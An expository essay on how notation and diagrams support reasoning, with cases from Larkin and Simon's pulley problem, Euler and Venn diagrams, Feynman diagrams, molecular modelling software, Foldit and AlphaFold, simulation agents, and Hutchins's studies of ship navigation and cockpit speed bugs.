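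Similar notation often helps students carry rules from one subject to another. The signs for combining sets, ∪ and ∩, resemble the logical signs for "or" and "and", ∨ and ∧, and obey similar laws. A student who knows one subject can guess many of the rules of the other before fully understanding them.

Landy and colleagues admit that the evidence is not enough to overturn the translational view, and that people probably use different methods at different times, including conscious rules. They also point out that some animals with similar visual systems never get far in mathematics. Leonhard Euler did much of his work after going almost completely blind. He can't have been reading the symbols off the page, though he may have imagined them, which the perceptual account allows for.

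For comparing people with machines, the effect of notation matters more than which account of the inner code is right. Just moving the symbols around changed the students' accuracy from about 55% to 94%, so good notation helps a great deal even when people know all the rules.

### Search, recognition and inference

A diagram uses the page much more than a formula does. Larkin and Simon divide problem solving into search (finding the relevant facts), recognition (noticing that they fit a rule), and inference (applying the rule). They compare how much of each a solver must do when using a list of sentences and when using a diagram that contains the same information.

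One of their examples is a problem about pulleys. Weight W1 hangs from one end of a rope that goes over pulley A, and the other end helps hold up weight W2. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which goes over pulley B and under pulley C to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C also helps hold up W2. The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing, there is no friction, and nothing moves. The task is to find the ratio of W2 to W1.

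Everyone whom Larkin and Simon watched try this problem reached for pencil and paper and drew something like this:

```
===========================  ceiling
          |            |
        ( B )          |
       x|   |y         |z
        |   (    C     )
      ( A )      |
     p|   |q     |s
    [W1]  [  W2  ]
```

Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of 25 items. Assuming W1 weighs 1 unit, the solution takes seven steps, and they counted how many items a simple solver would have to check at each step.

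| Step | Inference | Items checked in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W1 hangs only from *p*, so *p* carries 1 | 25 |
| 2 | *p* and *q* are the same rope, so *q* carries 1 | 7 |
| 3 | *p* and *q* both pull down on A, so *x* carries 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 |
| 4 | *x* and *y* are the same rope, so *y* carries 2 | 19 |
| 5 | *y* and *z* are the same rope, so *z* carries 2 | 14 |
| 6 | *y* and *z* together hold up C, so *s* carries 2 + 2 = 4 | 22 |
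| 7 | *q* and *s* together hold up W2, so W2 weighs 1 + 4 = 5 | 31 |
| | Total | 138 |

The first and last steps take longest because the solver has to search the entire list to make sure that no other rope is holding up the weight. By step 7, the six earlier results have brought the list to 31 items. With the diagram, the solver makes the same seven inferences with almost no searching, because everything connected to a pulley is next to it on the page and there are at most two neighbouring places to look from any point. A few wrong turns are possible, but they fail immediately.

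The figure of 138 comes from a model that assumes the solver reads the list in order. An index of which items mention which rope would remove most of the searching, much as sorting atoms into boxes does for a program that looks for neighbouring atoms in a protein. People find it hard to keep such an index in their heads, but a computer can build one easily, so the diagram saves a person much more work than it would save a computer.

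Larkin and Simon's second example, from geometry, is mainly about recognition. Two lines cross each other between two parallel lines, and one of them cuts the other's segment in half. The task is to prove that the two resulting triangles are congruent. The problem doesn't list the triangles' sides and angles, so a solver working from sentences has to construct them before applying any theorem. In their program, the original problem had 15 elements. Rules for spotting points, segments, angles and triangles added 78 more in 41 steps, and after that the geometry itself took only five steps. Someone with a drawing can see the triangles at once. Larkin and Simon assume that this takes essentially no effort, which is a reasonable approximation for two triangles but would not be for two hundred.

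They found that diagrams and sentences differed least in inference. Both versions of the pulley problem take seven inferences, and both versions of the geometry proof need the same theorems. Solvers can save inferences by learning more powerful rules, such as treating a rope as having one tension throughout instead of deriving this from Newton's laws every time, but these rules work equally well with sentences.

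The savings also depend on the reader's skill. Physics teachers often complain that students refuse to draw diagrams. Larkin and Simon suspect that these students have not learned to make inferences from a diagram, in which case it is of little use to them. Similarly, a strong chess player recognizes a line of empty squares running towards the opponent's side as an open file, while a beginner sees only some empty squares.

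### A graph and an equation for the same tax

Diagrams can also help with subjects that are not spatial. Economists draw a falling line for the amount that people will buy at each price and a rising line for the amount that producers will sell. The market price is where the lines cross. A tax of *k* dollars per item raises the supply line by *k*. Anyone who draws this can see that the new crossing is higher, though by less than *k*, and that people buy less.

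Larkin and Simon suggest reaching the same conclusions by algebra as an exercise. For straight lines, let buyers pay *a* − *bQ* for a quantity *Q*, and let sellers ask *c* + *dQ*. Setting the two equal gives *Q* = (*a* − *c*)/(*b* + *d*). The tax replaces *c* with *c* + *k*, so the quantity falls by *k*/(*b* + *d*), and the price rises by

*k* × *b*/(*b* + *d*)

This is less than *k* because *d* is positive. If *b* and *d* are equal, buyers and sellers each bear half of the tax. The algebra takes longer, but it produces an exact amount, which the sketch does not. But the sketch also works for curves, as long as one falls and the other rises, while this formula works only for straight lines. Economists who know both can use the sketch to see the direction of a change and the algebra to calculate its size.

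### Free rides

The logician Atsushi Shimojima has a name for conclusions that appear in a diagram without anyone having to work them out. He calls them free rides. Blake, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Free Rides and Observational Advantages in Set Visualizations*, give an example about people who have travelled:

- All visitors to Denmark have also been to Germany.
- Nobody has been to both Germany and Mali.
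- All visitors to Oman have also been to Denmark.
- All visitors to Uganda have also been to Denmark.
- Nobody has been to both Uganda and Oman.

To draw this, one makes a circle for Germany, puts Denmark inside it, puts Oman and Uganda side by side inside Denmark, and places Mali outside everything. The Uganda circle is inside the Germany circle, so everyone who visited Uganda visited Germany, though this isn't stated in any of the sentences. The sentences cover five of the ten pairs of countries, and the drawing shows how the other five are related without any extra steps.

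Blake and colleagues tested whether free rides help people in practice. They recruited 404 adults online and asked each of them 20 multiple-choice questions with five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. One group saw only sentences. The other groups also saw an Euler diagram (nested circles), a set of horizontal bars, or a Venn diagram, in which the curves overlap in every possible way and shading marks the empty combinations.

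| | Correct | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 51.1% | 48 seconds |
| Sentences and Euler diagram | 91.0% | 30 seconds |
| Sentences and bars | 87.6% | 29 seconds |
| Sentences and Venn diagram | 51.1% | 43 seconds |

The Euler diagrams and the bars helped a great deal, but the Venn diagrams made no difference overall, even though they offered the same free rides. The Venn diagrams helped with questions about whether two groups had anyone in common, but on questions about whether one group contained another, people did worse with a Venn diagram than with no diagram (50% versus 60%). Even these scores probably overstate how well the Venn diagrams worked, because 54 people in that group gave up or ran out of time, compared with 11 in the Euler group.

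The perceptual account helps to explain this. An Euler diagram shows that everyone who visited Uganda also visited Germany by placing the Uganda curve inside the Germany curve, which the reader can see at a glance. A Venn diagram for five countries has 32 regions, and to reach the same conclusion the reader has to check that all eight regions inside the Uganda curve but outside the Germany curve are shaded. Shimojima's free rides save the reader a deduction, but finding the conclusion in the diagram can be just as much work.

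### Unwanted details and too many regions

People use Venn diagrams despite the success of nested circles because a drawing of nested circles often has to include details that nobody knows. If the last sentence is removed from the example, some people might have visited both Uganda and Oman. The two circles must still be drawn as separate, overlapping, coinciding, or with either one inside the other. Each of these five drawings suggests something that the sentences leave open, and a reader who sees only one may mistake an arbitrary choice in the drawing for a fact. Shimojima, whose book on diagrams comes from CSLI Publications, calls this over-specificity. Sentences don't have this problem because a writer can leave out what is unknown.

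Euler, who popularised the circles in 1768, needed three drawings for a single argument. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams* (2001) discusses the example, which in everyday terms might be that no fish is a mammal and some pets are fish, so some pets are not mammals. The premises leave open whether all, some or no mammals are pets, so the circle for pets could surround the circle for mammals, partly overlap it or lie outside it. The reader has to find the conclusion in all three drawings.

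John Venn objected in 1881 that such circles can show only how groups are actually related, not the "imperfect knowledge" that people usually have. In his own diagrams, one draws every possible combination of sets and then shades those known to be empty. An unshaded region may or may not contain something. This solves the problem of unwanted details, but each new set doubles the number of regions by splitting every existing one in two. For *n* sets there are 2ⁿ regions, counting the one outside all the curves, so three sets need 8 regions and ten need 1,024.

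Circles can't show every combination of more than three sets. Two circles cross at no more than two points, so a fourth circle can meet the other three at no more than six. Those points divide it into at most six arcs, each of which cuts one existing region in two. Three circles make 8 regions, so four make at most 14, but four sets need 16. For four or more sets, people have to draw ellipses or stranger shapes, which are harder to follow, whereas adding another set in words may take only one more sentence.

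Other attempts to make diagrams more expressive have also made them harder to read. The American philosopher Charles Peirce added crosses, small circles and connecting lines to Venn's diagrams so that they could represent statements such as "either all A are B, or some A is B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as more expressive but much less clear, and Peirce himself complained of its complexity. Logicians have since proved that diagrams can be as rigorous as sentences, but readers can take in less at a glance as diagrams become more expressive.

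### Feynman diagrams

Physics has a famous kind of diagram that shows how much drawings can help with a very difficult calculation, and where they stop helping. An electron behaves like a tiny magnet, and it is about 0.1% stronger than the simplest quantum theory predicts. Physicists call the excess the anomalous magnetic moment. Nearly all of it comes from the electron's interaction with light, which physicists calculate as a series:

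*C*₁(α/π) + *C*₂(α/π)² + *C*₃(α/π)³ + …

Here α is about 1/137, so α/π is about 0.0023 and the terms shrink quickly. Finding the coefficients is the difficult part. Each is a sum of integrals, one for each way the electron can emit and reabsorb photons, the particles of light.

In the late 1940s, Richard Feynman began to draw these possibilities, with a straight line for an electron and a wavy line for a photon. Each line and junction in a Feynman diagram stands for a factor in the integral. A physicist can therefore find the contributions to a coefficient by drawing every diagram of the right size, then write down the integrals from the drawings without going back to the underlying theory each time. The drawings make it much easier to notice a missing or double-counted contribution. They add no information, however, and Julian Schwinger calculated the first term, α/2π or about 0.00116, without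 them in 1948.

The first term needs only one diagram. After that the numbers grow quickly:

| Power of α/π | Number of diagrams |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 72 |
| 4 | 891 |
| 5 | 12,672 |

Physicists call the last row the tenth order, because they count powers of the electron's charge and α contains the charge squared. At a minute per diagram, someone could draw all 12,672 in about 26 working days, but evaluating them is harder. *Tenth-Order Electron Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2014) covers the 6,354 diagrams in which no photon briefly turns into a pair of charged particles, which lead to integrals in 13 dimensions. No drawing of a function in 13 dimensions would let a person estimate its integral by eye. A grid with just ten points along each dimension would have ten trillion points, so physicists have a computer sample the function at random places and take an average.

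But the diagrams are still useful at this stage. Two calculations for these 6,354 diagrams gave results that differed by about five times their combined uncertainty, far too much to be chance. To find the cause, Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of the tenth-order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment*, used the structure of the diagrams to divide both calculations into 389 matching parts. No single part differed significantly, but in 98 parts whose diagrams shared a structure, the small differences were not random and together accounted for the discrepancy.

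The total can be far off even when every part looks fine. Suppose each of the 98 parts is off by half its uncertainty, always in the same direction, and the uncertainties are equal and independent. In units of one part's uncertainty, the errors add up to 98 × 0.5 = 49, while the combined uncertainty is only √98, or about 9.9. The total is then off by about five times its uncertainty. Aoyama and colleagues had a computer evaluate the 98 parts again with more samples. Physicists had used the diagrams to work out where to look, but they could not have done the integrals without a computer.

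If notation and diagrams work by relying on vision, they have vision's limits. People take in two dimensions at a glance and a third with some help, they can attend to only a few objects at a time, and they group things that look alike whether or not they belong together. A built-in representation that was not based on vision could avoid these limits, but it would still face those that come from the problem itself. For example, the number of combinations doubles with each new set, so a computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need about 36 years to go through all the combinations of 60 sets.

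## Molecular modelling software

A flat drawing looks three-dimensional when it rotates. Cyrus Levinthal, a physicist turned molecular biologist, used this effect in the first interactive display of molecules, which he built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. He heard in 1964 that a computer could make an object appear to rotate on a screen. Within three weeks, according to Macagno, Honig and Chasin (2014), in *Cyrus Levinthal*, he had learned enough programming to show a rotating alpha helix, a spiral that occurs in many proteins. The display, an oscilloscope, drew molecules as single-colour wire frames. History of Information's *Cyrus Levinthal Builds the First System for Interactive Display of Molecular Structures* describes how the user controlled the speed of rotation by resting a hand on a globe, an ancestor of the trackball.

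Levinthal wanted to study how proteins, which are chains of amino acids, fold into particular shapes. He realised that a protein could not reach its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and a computer that tried a trillion per second would need more than 10²⁸ years to try them all.

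Levinthal therefore left the search to the person and the arithmetic to the computer. *Are there pathways for protein folding?* (Levinthal, 1968) describes a system in which the investigator pushed or pulled one part of the molecule relative to another, as with a physical model. The program then adjusted the atoms to lower the energy, but only as far as the nearest minimum. If that was the wrong minimum, the investigator had to notice and pull the molecule out of it. Levinthal got a plausible structure for the protein cytochrome *c* in this way, but could not tell whether his folding route was the only one. In *Molecular Model-Building by Computer* (Scientific American, 1966), he had written that it was too early to judge how useful the combination of person and computer would be.

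### From coordinates to a judgement

Modelling programs still divide the work in roughly this way.

| Step | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic coordinates | reads the positions from a file | chooses the structure |
| Energy function | adds up the energy | chooses the constants |
| Minimisation or simulation | moves the atoms | sets the temperature, surroundings and length |
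| Three-dimensional picture | draws the molecule | chooses what to show and hide |
| Rotation and probing | redraws it and updates the forces | turns it, pulls it, measures distances |
| Judgement | supplies numbers | decides what the result means and what to try next |

The energy function is the part that a person could least do by hand. A common form has five terms:

```
E =  sum over bonds     of  kb (r - r0)^2
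   + sum over angles    of  ka (A - A0)^2
   + sum over torsions  of  kt [1 + cos(n T - d)]
   + sum over pairs     of  4 e [(s/r)^12 - (s/r)^6]
   + sum over pairs     of  C q1 q2 / r
```

The first term treats each bond as a spring with stiffness kb and resting length r0. The second does the same for the angle A between two neighbouring bonds. The third covers torsion, or twisting around a bond, where T is the angle of twist, n is the number of preferred positions in a full turn, and d sets where they are. The last two terms apply to pairs of atoms not bonded to each other, a distance r apart. The fourth is the van der Waals energy, which makes atoms attract weakly at a distance and repel strongly when close. It is lowest, at −e, when r is about 1.12s, and rises to +43e at 0.8s, so atoms behave almost like hard balls. In the last term, q1 and q2 are the charges of the two atoms and C is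 a constant.

The first term treats a bond as a spring that never breaks, so this function cannot describe a chemical reaction. Chemists model reactions with approximate quantum mechanics or, increasingly, with a neural network trained to predict the energy, as *Elements and roadmap for interactive molecular graphics and modeling "in the Holodeck"* (2026) reports.

The program minimises the energy by repeatedly moving the atoms in directions that reduce it, until no small move reduces it further. To simulate motion, the program calculates the force on each atom from the slope of the energy, F = −dE/dx, uses Newton's laws to move every atom over a short time step, and repeats. The usual step is one or two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds).

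*Interactive molecular dynamics in virtual reality from quantum chemistry to drug binding* (O'Connor, Bennie and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which a user can pull on an atom while the simulation runs. The program adds an energy U for the pull to the molecule's own energy E, so that F = −dE/dx − dU/dx. The rest of the molecule responds according to the same physics. In one version, the pull is strongest when the user's hand is a nanometre from the atom, at the simulation's scale, and falls to about 5% of that at three nanometres, which prevents accidental yanks.

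Kieron Burke, a visiting professor who tried the system, threaded a methane molecule through a carbon nanotube and then began tying a small protein chain into a knot. He said the chain felt very different from the tube, although his hands touched nothing. The forces holding the chain in shape are much weaker than the bonds in the tube, so he had to move differently to get the response he wanted. O'Connor and colleagues suspect that the brain combines what people see with their sense of where their hands are.

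### What the picture leaves out

Myoglobin has 720,000 pairs of atoms even without its hydrogens. A drawing of it shows about 1,200 bonds and perhaps a few dozen dotted lines for other attractions. In the body, the protein is also surrounded by water. A simulation that includes the hydrogens and 8,000 water molecules has about 26,500 atoms and 350 million pairs. Programs simplify the calculation for distant pairs but still have to account for the combined effect of those pairs, and none of this is visible on the screen.

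Most users would not want to see the water, because it would hide the protein. O'Connor and colleagues usually simulate it without drawing it. But the water greatly affects the forces. Two opposite unit charges 0.3 nanometres apart have an attraction energy of about 110 kilocalories per mole in a vacuum. Bulk water reduces this by a factor of about 80, to 1.4, but a drawing of the two charges looks the same in both cases.

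Entropy is harder to draw because it depends on how many arrangements a molecule could be in. Suppose a molecule has one arrangement with the lowest energy and 20 others that are each one kilocalorie per mole higher. At room temperature, it spends about 5.4 times as long in the lowest-energy arrangement as in any one of the others, but because there are 20 others, it spends about 79% of its time among them. A program that minimises the energy will draw only the lowest-energy arrangement, in which the molecule spends about 21% of its time.

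Molecular modelling software can show motion as a film, but a film of every step would be too long to watch. At one femtosecond per step, a microsecond of simulated time requires a billion steps, which would take more than a year to watch at 30 frames per second. People therefore watch a small sample of the frames and may miss a brief event between them.

A modelling program can report most of these things as numbers or graphs, if the user knows to ask for them. *Free energy along drug-protein binding pathways interactively sampled in virtual reality* describes how researchers used virtual reality to trace paths along which a drug can enter a protein, then used a computer to calculate the free energy, which includes entropy, along those paths. Users can find a path by hand and eye, but they can't tell that way how often a real drug would take it.

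### Virtual reality against a mouse and a touchscreen

O'Connor, Deeks and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling molecular conformations and dynamics in a multi-user virtual reality framework*, measured how much the means of handling a molecule matters. They set three tasks:

- pull a methane molecule through a carbon nanotube (time limit 180 seconds);
- reverse the twist of helicene, a spiral molecule (210 seconds);
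- tie a knot in a chain of 17 amino acids (180 seconds).

At the University of Bristol, 32 students and researchers did the first two tasks. Another 32 people did the third at a conference on biomolecular simulation. After practising on a simple molecule, everyone tried a mouse, a touchscreen, and a virtual-reality headset with two hand controllers, in varying order. All three devices used the same simulation and drawing software at the same frame rate. Most participants had never used virtual reality, but they presumably used a mouse every day.

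People threaded the nanotube about twice as fast in virtual reality. They reversed the twist at a similar average rate on all the devices, though the median time was 30–40% shorter in virtual reality than on the touchscreen. The best way to reverse the twist is a flat circular movement, which suits a flat screen. The knot was very difficult to tie with a mouse or touchscreen, and *OMG-VR* (2019), from the same laboratory, reports an advantage of about tenfold for virtual reality on that task.

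Tying the knot took time with a mouse or touchscreen because people had to switch between moving atoms and turning the view. With a mouse, they could move an atom only in the plane of the screen, and had to turn the view to check whether the loop was in the right place. To do that, they had to let go of the molecule, which kept moving, and several participants lost the loop while they were looking at it from another side. On the touchscreen, dragging a finger could either turn the view or pull an atom, and people sometimes did one when they meant the other. In virtual reality, they moved their heads to look and used their hands to pull. Of the 44 people who gave an opinion, 41 preferred virtual reality.

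The tenfold figure is rough because a success rate is uncertain when few people finish the task. If only four did, the usual error estimate would be 50%. But a separate group of 12 showed the same pattern, so the direction of the result is fairly secure.

None of the tasks required much chemistry. The participants knew what they had to do, and had even watched a video of the knot. The experiment therefore measured how long it takes to carry out an idea. Handling molecular models is only part of a chemist's work, so doing it ten times faster speeds up a whole project by much less.

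Handling virtual molecules can also help people search for ways that molecules bind and react. In *Interactive molecular dynamics in virtual reality for accurate flexible protein-ligand docking*, Deeks, Walters and colleagues (2020) had experienced users guide drug molecules into three proteins. The users reproduced the positions known from crystals within five to ten minutes, and beginners with brief training found routes about as quickly. In another project, O'Connor and colleagues had a graduate student spend about an hour in virtual reality pulling a reactive molecule towards a small hydrocarbon from different directions. They then trained a neural network on the resulting arrangements of atoms. It predicted energies very well along the likely course of the reaction, evidently because the student had explored relevant arrangements. It did less well elsewhere, and a network trained on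 a conventional grid of arrangements did better with unlikely ones.

### Foldit

Foldit, an online game about protein folding, tests how far people without training can get with such tools. It grew out of Rosetta@home, a project that ran the folding program Rosetta on volunteers' home computers and showed its progress as a screen saver. In *Protein designer David Baker*, the biochemist David Baker recalls that some volunteers wrote to say the computer was doing a poor job and they could do better.

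In the game, players receive a badly folded protein and try to improve its score, which is the Rosetta energy with the sign reversed. They can pull on the chain, hold parts together with "rubber bands" or freeze them in place. On command, the program packs the side chains, minimises the energy and rebuilds short stretches. It also marks likely faults, such as atoms too close together, empty spaces, and oily parts exposed to water when they should be buried. Players can see a hole that needs filling without knowing any biochemistry, and few of the best players worked in the field.

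In *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*, Cooper, Khatib and colleagues (2010) compared players with Rosetta's automatic method on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. They measured the error of each side's best-scoring model as the root-mean-square distance, in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), between corresponding carbon atoms in the model and the real protein.

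| Protein | Amino acids | Foldit error | Rosetta error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2kpo | 99 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 2kky | 102 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 3epu | 136 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 2kpt | 116 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 3lur | 158 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 2kpm | 81 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 2kk1 | 135 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 3nuf | 105 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 2ki0 | 36 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 2knr | 118 | 10.6 | 5.7 |

Cooper and colleagues count five proteins on which Foldit players beat Rosetta, three draws, and two on which Rosetta was closer but still basically wrong. The players' advantage was large only on the first two proteins, and they did so badly on the last one that the average errors are almost the same, 4.4 for Foldit and 4.5 for Rosetta.

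In the first, two neighbouring strands were in each other's places. To swap them, a player had to pull much of the protein apart, which made the score worse before it got better. About 8% of players managed it. Rosetta produced some partly swapped structures but discarded them because their energy was too high. This is the same hollow problem that arose in Levinthal's system, and the players solved it as he had hoped, by seeing what the finished structure would look like. They had much more trouble starting from a fully stretched chain, which gave them little to correct by eye.

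Foldit players later designed new proteins, for which the search is even larger. *Protein engineering* (2026) gives the number of possible sequences of 100 amino acids as about 10¹³⁰. In a 2019 study by Koepnick and colleagues, which *Recent advances in de novo protein design* summarises, players made more than ten million models. The developers tested 146 of the best in the laboratory and found that 56 (38%) folded well. They also determined the structures of four, which closely matched the players' models. The tested designs were a tiny selection, but the results show that untrained people with this software can design proteins that fold as intended.

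*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a contest in which trained crystallographers, undergraduates, Foldit players and automatic programs all built models of the same protein from experimental data. A team of Foldit players produced the most accurate model, but the contest covered only one protein and the players could pool their efforts.

### AlphaFold as something to look up

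For most single proteins, nobody now needs to solve the kind of puzzle that Cooper and colleagues set. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids and from related sequences in other organisms. A public database holds more than 200 million of these predictions, so a biologist can type in a protein's name and see its shape in under a minute. In terms of the earlier table, AlphaFold supplies the coordinates, and a person can still simulate, draw and probe the structure.

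The user receives the coordinates, a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid, and an estimate of the error in the position of each amino acid relative to every other. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence. Scores below 50 often indicate a part of the protein with no fixed shape.

People can easily misread the result if they look only at the picture. Suppose a protein has two compact parts joined by a flexible link. Each part may score 95, so the whole drawing looks reliable, but the angle between them is little more than a guess. Only the third output, a square grid of estimated errors, shows this. The version of AlphaFold behind most of the database also predicts only protein atoms. Its model of myoglobin therefore has an empty space in place of haem, the iron-containing group that holds the oxygen. A biochemist will notice this immediately, but a beginner may think the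 space is a natural part of the protein.

AlphaFold 2 works with far more numbers than it outputs. For myoglobin, which has 153 amino acids, the user gets about 3,600 coordinates, 153 confidence scores and 23,409 error estimates. Internally, the network keeps 128 numbers for every pair of amino acids, about three million in all, and revises them through 48 blocks of processing. The database does not include these numbers, though someone who runs the program can save them. They are not distances or angles, and no standard drawing would make them readable. The user therefore gets an excellent answer without the intermediate information that led to it, whereas a Foldit player who swaps two strands can at least explain the change.

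### Agents that run the software

Using this software has long meant learning its commands. *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) lists the steps required for even a routine job in LAMMPS, a widely used simulation program: choosing an energy function, writing the input script, tuning parameters, managing the run and processing the results. A chemist who knows exactly what to calculate may still need days to learn the commands.

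AI agents now do much of the work in molecular modelling. *MDAgent2* (2026) mentions several early ones, including ChemCrow for chemistry and MDCrow for molecular simulation. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) includes DynaAgent, which uses three agents to prepare, run and analyse simulations of a protein and a drug, and corrects errors along the way. In *ChatAtom* (November 2026), the user types a request in ordinary language. One agent chooses the energy function and plans the stages, and others write, review and run the scripts, make the pictures and interpret the results. A single request produced a simulation of cracks spreading through copper and aluminium.

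These agents do most of the tasks in the person's column of the table, including a first attempt at the judgement, but they depend on the same outside programs as the chemist. To find out how a crack spreads, the agent writes a script, sends it to LAMMPS in a tool call (a request to an outside program) and reads the output. It writes the script much faster than a person could, but waits just as long for the simulation.

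The agents also make mistakes that are hard to spot. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) distinguishes loud errors, which stop the program or produce a warning, from silent ones, which do neither. In one of three test tasks, its agent had to measure how far lithium ions move in a battery fluid. LAMMPS can check a script's syntax before running it, but the basic version of the agent still chose a wrong option that caused a silent error.

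Suppose, for example, that the ions' average squared displacement is really 100 square ångströms, but the whole sample also drifts by 5 ångströms during the run. A script that fails to subtract the drift will give 100 + 5² = 125, which is 25% too high. The program has correctly calculated the wrong quantity, like the calculator that displays 55,665 after someone leaves off a digit. A chemist who wrote the script might remember the drift, but one who typed a sentence and received a finished report has to think of checking for it.

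## Distributed cognition: calculation spread over people and instruments

When a large navy ship enters harbour, up to ten people and a set of instruments share the work of calculating its position. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist with many years' experience of ocean navigation, studied such teams aboard ship and described them in his book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995).

Hutchins's approach, distributed cognition, studies thinking as a process spread over people, instruments and records. In *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, Hutchins (2010) argues that researchers should choose the size of the system they study to suit the question. Sometimes the right unit is part of a brain, and sometimes it is a whole ship's bridge. The bridge is easier to observe, because a researcher can hear one sailor read out a number and see another write it down, but can't watch a number pass through someone's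 head.

### One position fix

For most of a voyage, one person does all the navigation. In confined waters the calculations may be too much for one person, so a team takes over, as Hutchins (1993) explains in *Learning to navigate*. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) summarises how the team in Hutchins's book took the USS *Palau*, a helicopter carrier, through San Diego harbour. The team usually fixed the ship's position every three minutes.

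The team found the ship's position using bearings. A bearing is the direction of a landmark from the ship, in degrees clockwise from north. If a lighthouse bears 090, or due east, the ship must be somewhere on the line that runs west from the lighthouse. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 2*, a course guide to the book, explains that it takes a second line to pick out one point. The team adds a third as a check. Each bearing goes through several media on its way to the chart.

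| Medium | Form of the information | What someone does next |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | a lighthouse in some direction | an operator on the side of the ship points a sight at it |
| Alidade (the sight) | a number on a compass scale | the operator reads out three digits |
| Telephone circuit | spoken digits | the recorder on the bridge writes them down |
| Bearing log | written digits | the recorder repeats them aloud to the plotter |
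| Hoey (a kind of protractor) | an angle | the plotter lines it up with the lighthouse on the chart |
| Chart | a pencil line | the plotter draws two more and sees where they cross |

The bearing is the same in all these media, but what people can easily do with it changes. Someone who had only the log would have to find the position by algebra. If a landmark is at (*x*₁, *y*₁) on a grid and its bearing is θ₁, the ship's position (*x*, *y*) satisfies

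(*x* − *x*₁) cos θ₁ − (*y* − *y*₁) sin θ₁ = 0

A second landmark gives a second equation. To solve the pair numerically, the navigator would have to look up two sines and two cosines, but the plotter solves it by drawing two lines.

Dividing the work also saves time. A civilian navigator often has to take the bearings and plot them alone, according to the manual chapter *Piloting*. A ship moving at 15 knots covers 500 yards a minute. If one person needs 20 seconds for each sighting, the ship moves almost 170 yards between bearings, so the three bearings are taken from different places. Operators on both sides of the ship can take the bearings with less time between them.

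Traditional navigators in Micronesia sail between islands without charts or instruments. Hutchins describes how they see the night sky as a compass with 32 points and use a mental image to work out problems of distance, speed and time. To judge their progress, they imagine islands beyond the horizon, including some that do not exist. Like the mental abacus, this is a built-in representation that people have learned, and it shows that the *Palau*'s instruments are one of several ways to do the calculation.

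### The three-minute rule

The positions on the chart also give the ship's speed. Navigators measure speed in knots, or nautical miles per hour, while the chart has a scale in yards. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards. If the ship covers *D* yards in *t* minutes, its speed is

(*D*/2,000) ÷ (*t*/60) = 0.03 × *D*/*t* knots

When *t* is 3, this becomes *D*/100. So a ship that covers 1,500 yards in three minutes is doing 15 knots. Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, 1,500 yards is three-quarters of a nautical mile, and 20 × 0.75 = 15.

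The navigator finds the speed without doing this arithmetic. He sets the points of his dividers on the two positions, then moves them to the yard scale and puts one point on zero. The other point falls on 1,500, and he ignores the last two zeros to get 15 knots. Whoever chose the three-minute interval did the division once for everyone who later used the rule. If the fixes were four minutes apart, the same ship would cover 2,000 yards, and the navigator would have to multiply by 0.0075.

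The rule is slightly inaccurate because a nautical mile is really about 2,025 yards, which makes the ship's true speed 14.8 knots, but the error rarely matters. A greater danger is that, as Hutchins (2007) notes, virtually all navigators can use the rule but few know why it works. If the team switches to fixes every two minutes, the ship will cover 1,000 yards between fixes, and a navigator who applies the rule from habit will get 10 knots instead of 15.

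Hutchins compares the rule with several other ways of finding the same speed. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* lists algebra on paper, a calculator, a nautical slide rule and a nomogram, which is a set of printed scales on which a straight edge laid across two known values shows the third. A calculator helps only with the arithmetic, which is not the hard part. Its user still has to remember the formula, rearrange it, convert yards to miles and minutes to hours, and press the keys in the right order. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 3* states more generally that each method of doing the calculation uses a different combination of mental and physical resources.

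### Speeds on a dial

An airliner's wing is shaped for high speed and would not hold the aircraft up at landing speed. Pilots therefore enlarge it in stages as they slow down, by extending panels called slats and flaps. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which increases with the square root of the aircraft's weight because lift increases with the square of the speed. The two pilots do not want to have to calculate that square root while they are preparing to land.

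*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how airline pilots keep track of the speeds they need for landing. Hutchins had made more than 100 flights as a cockpit observer, and he takes the procedure from an operations manual for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80. About half an hour before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display and turns a booklet of printed cards to the one for the nearest weight. For 122,000 pounds, the card lists 227 knots with the flaps and slats retracted, 177 with the slats extended, 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and 128 for landing with the flaps at 40 degrees. Each pilot then slides four markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of an airspeed dial to those four numbers.

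Once the bugs, which are movable markers on the airspeed dial, are set, neither pilot needs the numbers. A pilot calls for the next flap setting when the needle gets close to a marker, and doesn't have to remember a speed and compare it with the reading on the dial. The markers divide the dial into regions, each of which corresponds to one shape of the wing.

Pilots also use a fifth marker, the "salmon bug," in a way its designers never planned. It shows the target speed, and during the final approach the pilot who is not flying must speak up if the aircraft is more than five knots off. The base of the bug covers about ten knots on the dial, so the pilot only has to see whether the needle is pointing at any part of it, rather than subtract one speed from another. An engineer told Hutchins that the specifications did not give the width of the base. Its designers had drawn it to be easy to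 find without hiding more than one large mark on the scale.

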